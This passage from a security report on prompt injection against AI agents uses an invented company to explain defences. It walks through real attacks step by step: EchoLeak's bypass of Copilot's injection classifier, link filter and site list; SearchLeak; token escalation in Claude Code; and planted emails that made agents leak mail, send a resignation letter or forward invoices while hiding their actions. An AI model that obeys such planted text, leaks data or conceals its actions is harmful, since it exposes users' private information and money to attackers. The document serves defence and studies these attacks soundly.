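| Personal access token | Read or change every repository it covers | Months or years, unless its owner sets a shorter time |
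| Temporary cloud token | Whatever its cloud account allows, such as reading a customer database | Often about an hour |
| Permanent cloud key | The same | Until someone revokes it |

A model API key is usually the cheapest of these to lose. If Tolland's key has a spending limit of $200 a month, a thief can spend at most that much each month. With no limit, the thief can run up charges until somebody notices the bill.

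A stolen cloud credential can expose almost nothing or nearly the whole company, depending on its scope. If Tolland's pipeline uses a credential that covers only the storage folder where it uploads test results, a thief can only read or spoil some test results. Engineers in a hurry often use an administrator's credential instead because it works the first time. Even if that credential expires after an hour, a thief can use it to copy the customer database and create a new permanent key before then. A short lifetime therefore gives much less protection when the scope is broad.

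Repository tokens are hard to value because a thief can sometimes trade a weak one for a stronger one. RyotaK worked out such a trade for Claude Code:

1. The attacker gets a bug-sorting agent to leak a token that can only edit bug reports.
2. A trusted developer opens a bug report that asks Claude for help, which starts a second, more privileged workflow.
3. The attacker uses the stolen token to rewrite the developer's report before Claude reads it.
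4. Claude follows the new text, because the report comes from a trusted account, and leaks the values that let a job request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub.
5. The attacker requests the statement and presents it to Anthropic's server, which returns a token that can change the project's code and workflows.

The first token's permissions look harmless, and Anthropic's documentation had given editing bug reports as an example of access limited enough for an agent that anyone can use. The trade works only if the developer's request arrives within minutes, because a job's own token normally stops working when the job ends. Anthropic has since closed this route by making the agent ignore reports edited after the workflow starts.

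RyotaK's earlier trick with the GitHub App led to the same powerful token without needing a developer's request. A similar workflow ran in the repository for the Claude Code component itself, so an attacker could have put malicious code into every project that used the component. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

### Smaller scopes and separate keys

Microsoft recommends giving each workflow its own key with only the permissions it needs, and watching for use from new addresses or sudden jumps in traffic. If Tolland's bug-sorting agent and its publishing job share a key, a leak from the agent also exposes the publishing job, and Tolland has to interrupt both to replace the key. With separate keys, Tolland can see which one a thief is using and revoke only that one.

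Daelman also suggests restricting repository tokens to certain network addresses, so that a stolen token fails elsewhere. This works best if Tolland runs its jobs on its own machines, because GitHub's customers share the addresses of its standard machines, and an attacker could be a customer too.

After a leak, the company has to revoke the secret. Deleting the comment is not enough, because GitHub emails new comments to everyone who follows the report, and automated programs search public pages for keys.

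### Separate jobs for outside text and for secrets

Microsoft also tells companies to apply the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in October 2025. For a pipeline, it means that a workflow should never combine outsiders' text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Google's bug-sorting agent had all three. Splitting the work between two jobs on separate machines removes the combination. For Tolland's bug reports, it would work like this:

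1. The first job runs the agent. It can read the bug report and the public code, and holds no secrets.
2. The agent writes its answer in a fixed form, such as the report's number and one label.
3. A second job, which runs ordinary code and no language model, checks that the number belongs to the report that started the run and that the label is on Tolland's list.
4. The second job uses its own token to apply the label.

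GitHub built its Agentic Workflows around a similar division. It wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets", and they hand their proposed changes to a separate stage that carries them out.

One secret, the model API key, is awkward to remove because the agent needs it to run. Tolland can keep the key on another machine, in a small relay program that adds it to each request on the way to the model's provider. A deceived agent could still use the model through the relay, but it could not print the key.

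The fixed form in step 2 also limits how much an agent can leak if it gains access to a secret. With eight possible labels, each answer carries at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters contains 240 bits, so an attacker would need at least 80 bug reports to extract it one label at a time, whereas a single free-text comment could hold the whole key.

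Tolland can also shorten the agent's list of allowed tools, but should test that the software enforces it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google changed Gemini CLI in April to enforce its list even in the mode that skips confirmations, which automated jobs often use.

### Read access to one repository

Separate jobs would not have prevented GitLost. Noma's attack needed only the agent's permission to read private code and post a comment, not a secret from the agent. A second job that checked the comment's format would have let the comment through.

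The better fix is to let an agent that answers the public read only what the public can already read. A job's own token normally covers one repository, so Tolland mostly has to avoid adding a token with wider access. If the agent can read only the public repository for the pump-control software, even a stranger who deceives it completely can get only code that anyone could already download.

Some bugs do require a look at private code. A Tolland engineer could copy the relevant facts about these into a private bug tracker, where a second agent has access to the private repository and outsiders cannot see its replies. The engineer should rewrite the report instead of pasting it, because the second agent would read any injection in the pasted text. The injection could no longer make the agent leak private code in a public comment, but the agent might still leak it if it can open web pages or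 send mail.

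## Reading an executive's mailbox

A thief would learn far more about Tolland from its chief executive's mailbox than from its code, usually in plain language and with the figures attached. Like the release agent, the mail assistant can leak what it reads even if it cannot change anything.

### What the mailbox holds

Suppose Tolland is negotiating to buy a smaller company that makes pump seals. The chief executive's mail contains the highest price the board will pay, the lawyers' worries about the contract, and the papers for next week's board meeting. If the seal company's owner learned that Tolland would go up to 6 million dollars, they would find an offer of 5 million much less attractive. The mailbox also holds a complaint about a senior manager, next year's salary proposals and a list of jobs that may go. At a company with publicly traded shares, it would also hold financial results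 that investors have not seen. Few other employees' mailboxes contain all of this.

An attacker who can read a mailbox can also get into other accounts. Many services email a sign-in code to anyone who tries to log in, or a reset link to anyone who claims to have forgotten a password. A code typically expires within minutes, so the attacker has to request it and read it quickly, but a reset link often lasts an hour or longer. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security company's account of its attacks on Anthropic's browser assistant, describes the victim's inbox as "the skeleton key" for this reason.

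An assistant for executives usually searches more than email. If the chief executive asks what Tolland has offered for the seal company, the figure could be in an email, a spreadsheet or a chat with the finance director. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs, therefore searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal company sites and chat history (Ravia, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025).

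Copilot can open only what its user can open. This limit stops a junior employee from using it to read board papers, but gives little protection against an outsider whose text reaches the chief executive's Copilot, because the chief executive can open nearly everything.

### EchoLeak

Copilot's wide search made possible the best-documented mailbox attack so far, which the security startup Aim Security discovered in 2025 and named EchoLeak. Its official number is CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a peer-reviewed case study, reconstruct the attack from public information and did not reproduce it. It works as follows:

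1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary office guidance and never mentions AI.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something else. Copilot searches for relevant passages, finds some in the attacker's email, and adds them to the model's input next to the company's own documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive item in its input and writes it into a web address.
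4. Copilot's answer contains an image with that address. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the private data to the attacker.

For this to work, Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email from a full mailbox in response to a question the attacker could not see. Many assistants convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ravia's team at Aim did not know whether Copilot worked this way, but planned for something similar. They wrote one long email with many sections, each titled as a guide to a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved part of the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how often Copilot would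 have retrieved the email for a question about an acquisition.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click anything. In Reddy and Gujral's account, though, Copilot reads the attacker's email only after the employee asks it something. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which may make the attack sound more automatic than it was.

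EchoLeak could reach only what was in the model's input at that moment, not the whole mailbox. The input consisted of the retrieved passages, the earlier conversation and a few details such as the user's name. The victim's question helps the attacker, because asking about an acquisition brings documents about it into the input. A web address can also hold only about 2,000 characters if it is to work everywhere, which is too little for most board papers but plenty for a price, a salary or a sign-in code.

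### The safeguards that failed

Aim had to get past several of Microsoft's defences against this kind of attack. The first was a classifier, a separate model that looks for prompt injections and blocks them before they reach Copilot. Aim got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were for the human recipient. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

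Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the most common link format. Aim used a less common format that browsers displayed just as well.

The next obstacle was a *content security policy*, a list of the sites from which a browser may load material for a page. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would not load an image directly from it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address it received. The browser sent its request to that service, which passed it to the attacker's server. In an earlier version of the attack, Aim had used Microsoft's SharePoint in the same way, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

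Finally, Copilot normally names the emails it used for an answer, which might have made the victim suspicious. The attacker's email included an instruction not to name them, supposedly for compliance reasons.

The link filter and the list of sites were ordinary software with gaps that a programmer can permanently fix, while the classifier and the naming of sources depended on a language model's judgement.

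Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the process took unusually long partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

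According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said no customer was affected, and its advisory stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Outsiders cannot check this. Microsoft was in a good position to, because stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but its statement does not explain how it reached its conclusion. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. It worked against a real product, but there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data.

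### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of the corporate version of Copilot in much the same way. The attack in its *SearchLeak* (2026) started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link could carry a search query, which Copilot treated as a request from the user, so an attacker could write instructions into the link and send it by email or chat. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched their mailbox and put the title of a message into the address of an image. In Varonis's example, the title contained a security code.

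Copilot was supposed to turn any such image into harmless text, but it did so only after finishing the answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The list of approved sites failed as it had with EchoLeak, this time because it included Microsoft's Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives.

SearchLeak needed one click and exploited a flaw in the software around the model. Copilot's search page passed the attacker's words to the model as the user's request, so even a model that ignored every instruction in emails would have obeyed the attacker. Varonis says the attack used one new kind of flaw and two that web developers have known about for years.

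Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. It published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on June 4, and Varonis published the details on June 15. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of real attacks.

Varonis found another one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot, with a severity of 8.8. According to the United Nations University, Varonis's researchers kept asking Copilot why it had blocked an action until they learned from its answers how to get around the block.

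### Browser and mail assistants in summer 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks on AI agents from about ten days in July 2026 and argues that they share one flaw. All four involve an agent with private data and an outsider who can influence it, but their causes differ in ways that affect how to fix them. The table shows these differences for the attacks that concern mail or stored personal details.

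| Attack | What the user had to do | Where the flaw lay |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Ask an unrelated question | Model, link filter and list of approved sites |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) | Click a link | Software around the model |
| Forged click, Claude for Chrome (July 2026) | Have a hostile browser extension installed and, by default, click to approve | Software around the model |
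| Rogue agent, ChatGPT (July 2026) | Click a link | Software around the model |
| Memory leak, Claude chat (July 2026) | Have the assistant read a hostile page | Model and the rule on which pages it may open |
| Inbox summary, Claude for Chrome (August 2026) | Ask for a summary and, by default, approve a plan | Mainly the model |

Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, where it can use the accounts the user is signed in to. The security company Manifold found that another browser extension could fake a click on a button that starts one of nine built-in tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The Hacker News (2026) examined the code and confirmed that it never checks whether a click came from a person. By default, the user has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately. According to The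 Hacker News, the other extension must be able to run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site, while Constantin writes more broadly that any extension could fake the click.

The attacker cannot change the wording of the nine tasks, and The Hacker News describes no way for the mail to reach the attacker once the assistant has read it. A forged click could still help an attacker who had already emailed the victim an injection, because it would let them choose when the assistant reads the inbox. Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, and there was still no patch on July 14.

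The attack on ChatGPT used its Workspace Agents, which companies can connect to their mail and files. Zenity put instructions into a link, and one click made ChatGPT build and publish a new agent, according to The Decoder. The agent could use accounts the victim had already connected, such as Outlook, with every approval switched off. It checked the victim's mail every five minutes for new orders from the attacker. This agent could have kept reading mail until someone noticed it, whereas EchoLeak took one item per answer.

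According to Notebookcheck, Zenity's attack on Claude for Chrome used one prepared email and an everyday request to summarise the inbox to extract the victim's Gmail contents, even in the mode that asks before acting. It needed no special link or extension. Zenity reports that the victim did approve a plan to read emails and help with Google Drive. An approval step offers little protection when the same description fits both a legitimate plan and a malicious one.

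In August, Gareth Heyes of the security company PortSwigger presented flaws in webmail pages that let an email's content interfere with the page around it. One attack combined Gmail with Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, and could steal an access token for the chat service Slack. It required both a prompt injection and some action by the user, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Closing the exits

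Private data can leave an assistant only through something that contacts the outside world. Blocking all outside images in answers would have stopped both EchoLeak and SearchLeak in their final forms. Users would lose little, since an answer about a contract, for example, rarely needs an image from an outside website.

Microsoft already blocked most outside images, and the attackers used the exceptions. Varonis advises companies to assume that any approved site that fetches URLs on request could be used to leak data. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, warns against approving all of a cloud provider's addresses, because an attacker may be able to rent one. The safest list of approved sites contains only a server that the company controls and that doesn't fetch URLs on request.

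Removing outside links is more of a nuisance. If the seal company's lawyers send a link to the draft contract, the chief executive cannot follow it from the assistant's summary and has to find the original email. The assistant could instead show the full address and ask before opening it, but many legitimate links end in a long string of tracking code, where a stolen price would be hard to spot.

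An assistant could avoid SearchLeak's timing problem by removing any images and links before showing its answer, but the user would wait several seconds instead of reading along. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of the answer as the browser displays it, which avoids the wait but takes more care to build.

None of this helps if the assistant can open web pages itself. In the 2025 ShadowLeak attack, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research mode send out details from the user's Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's own cloud, so the victim's firewall could not block it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*. Researchers at Check Point have since found another way to get data out of ChatGPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

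Anthropic tried to block this route in its Claude chat assistant without removing web access. Willison (2026) explains that Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. An attacker therefore could not make it construct an address with a secret at the end. In July, however, Ayush Paul found that Claude would also follow links on a page it had opened. *Top Agentic AI security resources* (Adversa AI, 2026) reports that his page offered links arranged by letter, and that Claude leaked what it remembered about the user by following them one letter at a time.

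Each choice of link reveals a little information, as each choice of label would with Tolland's release agent. With ten links, one for each digit, leaking a six-digit sign-in code would take six page loads. A stricter rule would forbid the assistant from following links, but then it couldn't open a report it found in search results. Tolland could also remove the mail assistant's web access, but the chief executive would then need a separate assistant, with no access to mail, to look up the people at tomorrow's meeting.

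### Narrowing what the assistant reads

A company can also avoid putting outsiders' text and private data in the same input. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant search only internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. They write that "EchoLeak fails by design" if the assistant never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

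However, a chart in the same study lists this measure as failing to stop data from leaving without a click. Both assessments can be right, because the rule keeps the attacker's email out of the answer but doesn't stop data from leaving if hostile text gets in some other way. Reddy and Gujral did no experiments, so their ratings are theoretical.

Skipping outside mail hurts a chief executive more than most users, because so much of their important mail comes from outside lawyers, bankers, investors and customers. Suppose the seal company's lawyers raise the price this morning, and the chief executive asks for the latest on the deal. An assistant that skips outside mail would give the old price from last week's internal memo. It should at least say that it skipped outside mail, because an answer that looks complete may do more damage than no answer.

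Reddy and Gujral also propose that each answer draw on either internal or outside material, not both. The assistant could then summarise the lawyers' letter with no private files in its input to leak. But it could not compare the new price with the board's limit, which is what the chief executive most wants to know. The chief executive would have to read two separate answers and make the comparison.

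Tolland could let in mail from a short list of outside senders, such as its law firm and its bank. This recovers much of the lost usefulness, but an attacker who breaks into an account at the law firm can also get mail through. Sorting by sender also misses outside text in internal mail. If the finance director forwards a stranger's message, any injection in it arrives from a trusted colleague.

A milder option is to let the assistant read all mail but label outside mail as untrusted. The user loses nothing, but the protection is weak. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style influenced models more than its label did.

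The assistant does not need to see some of the most dangerous messages, such as sign-in codes and reset links. A mail rule can move these to a folder the assistant cannot read, where the chief executive can find them by hand in a few seconds. Board papers and personnel files are harder to decide on because an executive may want help with both. Tolland might let the assistant read the board papers, which the chief executive has to prepare from every month, but not the personnel files.

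## Sending and forwarding mail in an executive's name

The EchoLeak attack relied on gaps in several of Microsoft's safeguards to get one short item out of Copilot. An assistant that can send mail makes theft much easier, because it can attach a whole board paper to an ordinary message. It can also write to Tolland's staff as the chief executive, and they may follow its instructions.

### What the real account adds

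A company publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its *domain*, the part of its addresses after the @ sign. Those servers usually add a digital signature to each message. The recipient's mail server checks incoming mail against the list and verifies the signature, and the company publishes a policy for handling mail that fails both checks. These measures make it hard for a stranger to send mail from Tolland's exact address.

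Email authentication checks identify the domain a message came from but cannot show who decided to send it. If an injection leads Tolland's mail assistant to write to the finance director, the message passes the checks because it leaves from Tolland's own servers with a valid signature.

Criminals already impersonate executives without getting into their accounts. In September 2026 Microsoft described a campaign of more than a million emails sent between August 3 and 5. The attacker posed as chief executives and other senior managers of many companies, and asked each company's accounts payable department for a bank transfer of nearly 50,000 dollars. Each email contained a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow with the target company's name filled in, followed by a short, invented exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

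The fakes had flaws that a careful reader could find. The sender's name was the executive's, but the address was not. The older messages lacked the header details that a forwarded email normally carries. In one of them, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the accounts staff, but the invoice came from the executive. Microsoft does not say whether anyone paid. Even with these flaws, the emails would have brought in about ten payments, or nearly $500,000, if one recipient in 100,000 had paid.

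A message from a deceived assistant would have none of these flaws.

| | Impersonation from outside | Message from a deceived assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Someone else's, under the executive's name | The executive's own |
| Sender checks | Pass, if at all, for the wrong domain | Pass for the company's domain |
| Earlier messages | Invented | Genuine |
| Writing style | Guessed | Copied from sent mail |
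| Replies | Go to the attacker | Go to the executive's mailbox |

Only the last row favours the company. If the finance director writes back to ask whether the request is right, the question goes to the real mailbox, where the chief executive may see it. But the assistant may see it first and, if it answers routine mail, might confirm the request.

### The October 2026 invoice campaign

On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud campaign that also tried to use the target's mail agent. The company published its findings four days later, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes them in detail.

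To a human reader, the emails looked much like the ones Microsoft had seen. They carried invoices for about $88,000 from what appeared to be a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target company, and a 10 percent discount was about to expire. Most of the recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts and payments.

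The emails also contained an instruction, in invisible characters, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message, with the PDF invoice unchanged, to an address at the target's company that looked like an accounts payable mailbox. The address included a plus sign and a tag based on the controller's username. Many mail systems ignore such tags when delivering mail, so the attacker could personalise the address without a new mailbox for each target. The forwarded message would bounce if the company had no mailbox with the name before the plus sign, and Trent does not say whether any of the targets had one.

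The agent could get the invoice paid just by forwarding it, without making a payment or changing any bank details, because forwarding changes who the invoice seems to come from. An accounts clerk who gets an unexpected bill for 88,000 dollars from a stranger has good reason to question it, but if the same bill comes from the financial controller, the clerk may take the forwarded email as a decision to pay. Some companies also have software that adds any invoice arriving in the accounts payable mailbox to the payment queue. Someone normally still has to release the payment, but that person sees an entry in the queue and may never open the original email.

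The attacker had two chances with each message, since the controller might believe the visible request even if no agent obeyed the invisible one.

Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. No model forwarded an invoice in these tests, and Trent reports no case of an agent obeying the message or a company paying. In May, Darktrace, another email security company, reported a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026).

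The campaign is still a change from the summer. In June, when nearly all the injections Sublime saw targeted security filters, Scholten and Filar called agents that click links on their own "futuristic". By October, at least one criminal thought agents that forward mail were common enough to justify an extra line in each email. Trent expects the method to spread as QR codes did in phishing, but QR codes spread after they had made money for attackers, and nobody has shown that this method makes any.

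### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a planted email made an agent send mail. The agent runs in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and can use any site the user is signed in to.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find attacks. The model tried many approaches, and training strengthened the ones that succeeded. Before settling on an injection, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record of how the Atlas agent would reason and act after reading it. The model then revised the draft and tried again.

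In one attack, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request, followed the instructions, and sent the resignation letter in the user's name without ever writing the reply.

OpenAI gives no success rate for this attack. Its attacking model could read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, so a criminal would probably have needed more attempts. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask the user before sending an email, but does not say in its post whether Atlas asked in this case.

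OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. It also advises people not to give an agent broad instructions, such as to review their email and do whatever is needed, because a planted instruction can more easily pass for part of a vague task. That advice is hard for a chief executive to follow, since much of a mail assistant's purpose is to handle the inbox without detailed instructions. Following it may also not be enough, because the out-of-office request was already quite specific.

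Tolland would probably discover a fake resignation email quickly, because the chair of the board would phone the executive. A routine message that fits the day's business is more dangerous because nobody would think to check it.

### A payment of 247,500 dollars

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), published in August, shows how far such a dull message can go. The attack was a controlled demonstration, and it did not use prompt injection. Barracuda's testers started with control of an employee's account and gave orders to Microsoft's Copilot as if they were its user:

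1. They had Copilot create a rule that moved alerts about new sign-ins to the deleted items folder, so that the employee would not notice them.
2. Copilot worked out who the company's executives were and drafted an email to the chief executive in the employee's style, based on a conversation the two were already having.
3. The chief executive clicked a link in it. The link led through a server that copied the proof of a completed sign-in, so the testers could enter the chief executive's account without a second code.
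4. There they asked Copilot for a refresher on recent financial emails. It found a transfer of 247,500 dollars that was awaiting final approval.
5. Copilot drafted an email asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank details.
6. A forwarding rule sent the finance team's replies to the testers and hid them from the chief executive.

The finance team changed the details and paid. Barracuda does not say whether the team knew about the test, so the result is weak evidence of how often real staff would be fooled. It is better evidence that the request had few warning signs, since it came from the real account, named a real payment, and sounded like the chief executive.

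If the chief executive's own assistant could search and send mail, an attacker using prompt injection could skip the first three steps. But the attacker would have less control than Barracuda's testers, who could read each answer and decide what to ask next. The attacker would have to write the instructions in the planted email in advance and hope they fit what is in the mailbox.

### What else a mailbox opens

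Many systems outside the mailbox treat the ability to receive someone's email as proof of identity. An attacker can steal password reset links and sign-in codes more easily if the assistant can forward them. The newsletter skbdecoded describes a hypothetical injection that tells an assistant to forward the latest password reset email, delete the injected message, and mention neither action. Deleting the injected message delays the owner's discovery of the attack. Because sign-in codes expire quickly, an assistant that checks the inbox every minute puts them at greater risk than one that runs only when the chief executive asks for something.

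Some purchasing and expense systems also let a manager approve a request by replying to an email. They check that the reply came from the manager's address, and perhaps that it contains the right word. A mail assistant with permission to reply can meet both conditions, so it can complete an approval step that was supposed to involve a person.

Changes to suppliers' bank details often depend on email too. Small businesses are frequent targets for criminals because they tend to rely on trust and email, instead of an independent check, to approve payments and account changes, according to Australian government advice cited in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*. Companies that let an agent handle invoices may remove the last person from this process. In *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, Eftsure, which sells payment security, describes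 an agent with authority to change bank details as another confused deputy.

Applications connected to the mailbox give attackers more ways to reach it. *The modern attack chain* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article by a security company executive, describes app permissions and AI agents as new paths into a company's data and accounts.

### Two illustrations at Tolland

Both of these chains are invented.

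In the first, the attacker wants money. Tolland owes its motor supplier 60,000 dollars, due on Friday.

1. The attacker emails the chief executive as a possible customer. The email contains an injection.
2. The chief executive asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail.
3. The assistant obeys the injection and searches for payments that are due. It finds a conversation with the finance director about the motors.
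4. It replies in that conversation, with the attacker's account number as the supplier's new one.
5. The finance director updates the supplier's record and makes the transfer.

Tolland learns of the theft when the motor supplier asks for its money, perhaps weeks later, and a bank transfer is hard to recover by then. The purchasing agent's $20,000 card limit does not prevent the theft, because the finance director made the payment.

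Suppose one such email in ten gets the assistant to send the request, and the finance director acts on half of the requests. The attacker then succeeds with one email in 20, so each email is worth 3,000 dollars on average. Those numbers are guesses, but they show that Tolland can reduce its losses by either stopping the assistant from sending the request or making the finance director less likely to act on it.

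In the second chain, the attacker wants to change the pump-control software. The obvious route is to have the assistant forward a reset link for the chief executive's account on GitHub. This would probably fail, because GitHub requires people who contribute code to sign in with a second factor, and a new password doesn't replace it. Asking a person may work better:

1. The injection leads the assistant to write to the lead engineer as the chief executive. The message says that a contractor is starting today on an urgent fix for a customer, and gives the contractor's GitHub account.
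2. The lead engineer gives the account permission to change the code.
3. The attacker, who owns the account, adds a few harmful lines to the next version.
4. The pipeline tests the version, publishes it with Tolland's real credentials, and delivers it to the laboratories.

The release agent isn't involved in this, so Tolland's separation of its jobs and caches doesn't help. An approval step before publishing would help if the approver read the changes and the new account could not approve its own work.

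### Drafts without sending

The simplest way to break both chains is to let the assistant write messages but not send them. A draft stays in the mailbox until the chief executive sends it, and an injected message can be deleted with one click. Nylas, which sells tools for connecting software to mailboxes, says 80 percent of useful email-agent work doesn't require sending. That figure looks like a rule of thumb, but it is plausible, since sorting, summarising and drafting cover most of what an executive would delegate.

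Tolland has to check that the assistant cannot send mail. Gmail's standard permission for managing drafts also lets an app send them, while Microsoft's mail system has a separate permission for sending. With Gmail, Tolland would have to enforce the limit in the program around the model and give the model no tool for sending. Nylas advises keeping such rules in code rather than in the model's instructions.

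Drafts protect the company only if the chief executive reads them. Someone who sends 40 drafts in a row may not notice a new account number in one of them. The chief executive may also rely on the assistant's summary of the conversation, which an attacker can also influence. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that researchers at Forcepoint changed an AI summary by putting a forged conversation in an email. The attack could work with visible text that did not read like a command, so removing invisible characters would not have stopped it. John Bambenek, a security consultant quoted by ReversingLabs, worries that people will act on such summaries without reading the message.

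The screen where the chief executive presses "send" should show the full text, every recipient's complete address and the names of any attachments, all taken from the message itself. It could also mark any account number or web address that was not in the chief executive's request.

### Lists of permitted recipients

Approving every message may take too long if the assistant arranges dozens of meetings a week. Tolland could instead let it email a short list of people without approval and require approval for everyone else. Ordinary code would check the full email address against the list, because a display name is easy to fake.

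A list of approved recipients stops the assistant from sending the board papers to an unknown address. The list also needs to cover replies, which are easy to overlook. If the assistant can answer anyone who writes to the chief executive, it can answer an attacker, and its reply could include the most the board would pay for the seal company.

The list protects much less against fraud that uses internal email. The October campaign asked for the invoice to go to an address at the target's own domain, and both of the invented chains depend on a message to a colleague. Many companies would put all their own staff on the list by default. Tolland should leave off the finance team and anyone who can grant access to code, so that the assistant can draft emails to them but not send them. The chief executive's personal assistant, who mostly needs to know about meetings, could safely stay on.

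### No automatic forwarding

A forwarding rule can do more harm than a single message because it keeps working after the injection is gone. An administrator can block automatic forwarding to outside addresses for the whole company. That would have stopped Barracuda's testers from receiving the finance team's replies, but not from hiding the sign-in alerts, because the rule that hid them only moved mail to another folder. The assistant should therefore have no permission to create or change mailbox rules. The chief executive would lose little, because people rarely need a new rule and can make one by hand.

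When an agent forwards a single message with its own forwarding tool, the mail server treats it as ordinary outgoing mail, so a block on automatic forwarding doesn't stop it. Tolland would have to remove the tool separately or require the same approval for forwarding as for sending. The October instruction would then have produced, at most, a draft to accounts payable with an $88,000 invoice attached.

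Trent recommends testing such limits with harmless copies of known injections. Tolland could email them to a test mailbox connected to the same assistant and confirm that nothing leaves the mailbox. A company should repeat the test after each update, since a new version of the assistant may have new tools.

### A call to a known number

Even with these limits, a false request will sometimes reach the finance team, whether an agent or a criminal sent it. Before changing a supplier's bank details, the finance director should call the supplier on a number that Tolland already had. Calling a number given in the email can't verify the request, because whoever wrote the email chose that number.

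In the invented chain, a phone call to the motor supplier would confirm that its account had not changed, and the 60,000 dollars would stay at Tolland. A call would also have stopped the attack in Barracuda's demonstration, where the finance team replied by email and the replies went to the attacker. A newspaper column by Peta-Gaye Hardy, *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (2026), opens with a similar example, in which the supplier, invoice and amount were real, only the account number had changed, and nobody telephoned to check it.

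A call takes a few minutes and most suppliers rarely change banks, so the rule takes little time to follow. It matters most for urgent requests, which are also the ones where staff are tempted to skip it. The chief executive can help by telling the finance team in advance that the rule applies even to urgent emails from senior executives.

The rule has to cover new suppliers as well as changes to existing ones. The cybersecurity company in the October campaign might not have been in the target's records, which would have left no old account number to compare. For a new supplier, the finance team can find a telephone number independently and ask the person who supposedly ordered the service. The team should not process an 88,000-dollar invoice that has no matching order.

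The known number also has to be stored where the assistant cannot change it. If the assistant can edit the chief executive's contacts and the finance team shares them, an attacker could use an injection to replace the supplier's number a week before the false request arrives. Tolland could keep the numbers in its accounting system and give no agent access to it. The lead engineer needs a similar way to check requests, which at a company of Tolland's size may just mean walking down the corridor to ask whether there is a new contractor.

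## Which permissions make an attack most costly

Tolland can phone a supplier in a few minutes. Most other limits on an agent are less convenient, so a small company has to decide which permissions to cut first. It should start by listing everything the agent's accounts allow, which is usually more than the task needs.

### Five questions

The cost of a misused permission depends mainly on five things:

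- How large can one loss be? A card limit gives an exact answer. A mailbox has no such figure, because its value depends on what is in it that week.
- Can the company undo it? A chargeback can bring back a card payment, but nobody can make a rival forget a price.
- How soon does anyone notice? In Gray Swan's public contest, a hijacking counted only if it also stayed hidden from the user, as Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains. The damage can also come long after the attack. Chu describes a planted document that alters an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated task weeks later.
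- How many outsiders does it reach? A bad purchase hurts Tolland, while a bad software release hurts its customers too.
- Does it yield further credentials? If so, Tolland has to add whatever those credentials allow to the first loss.

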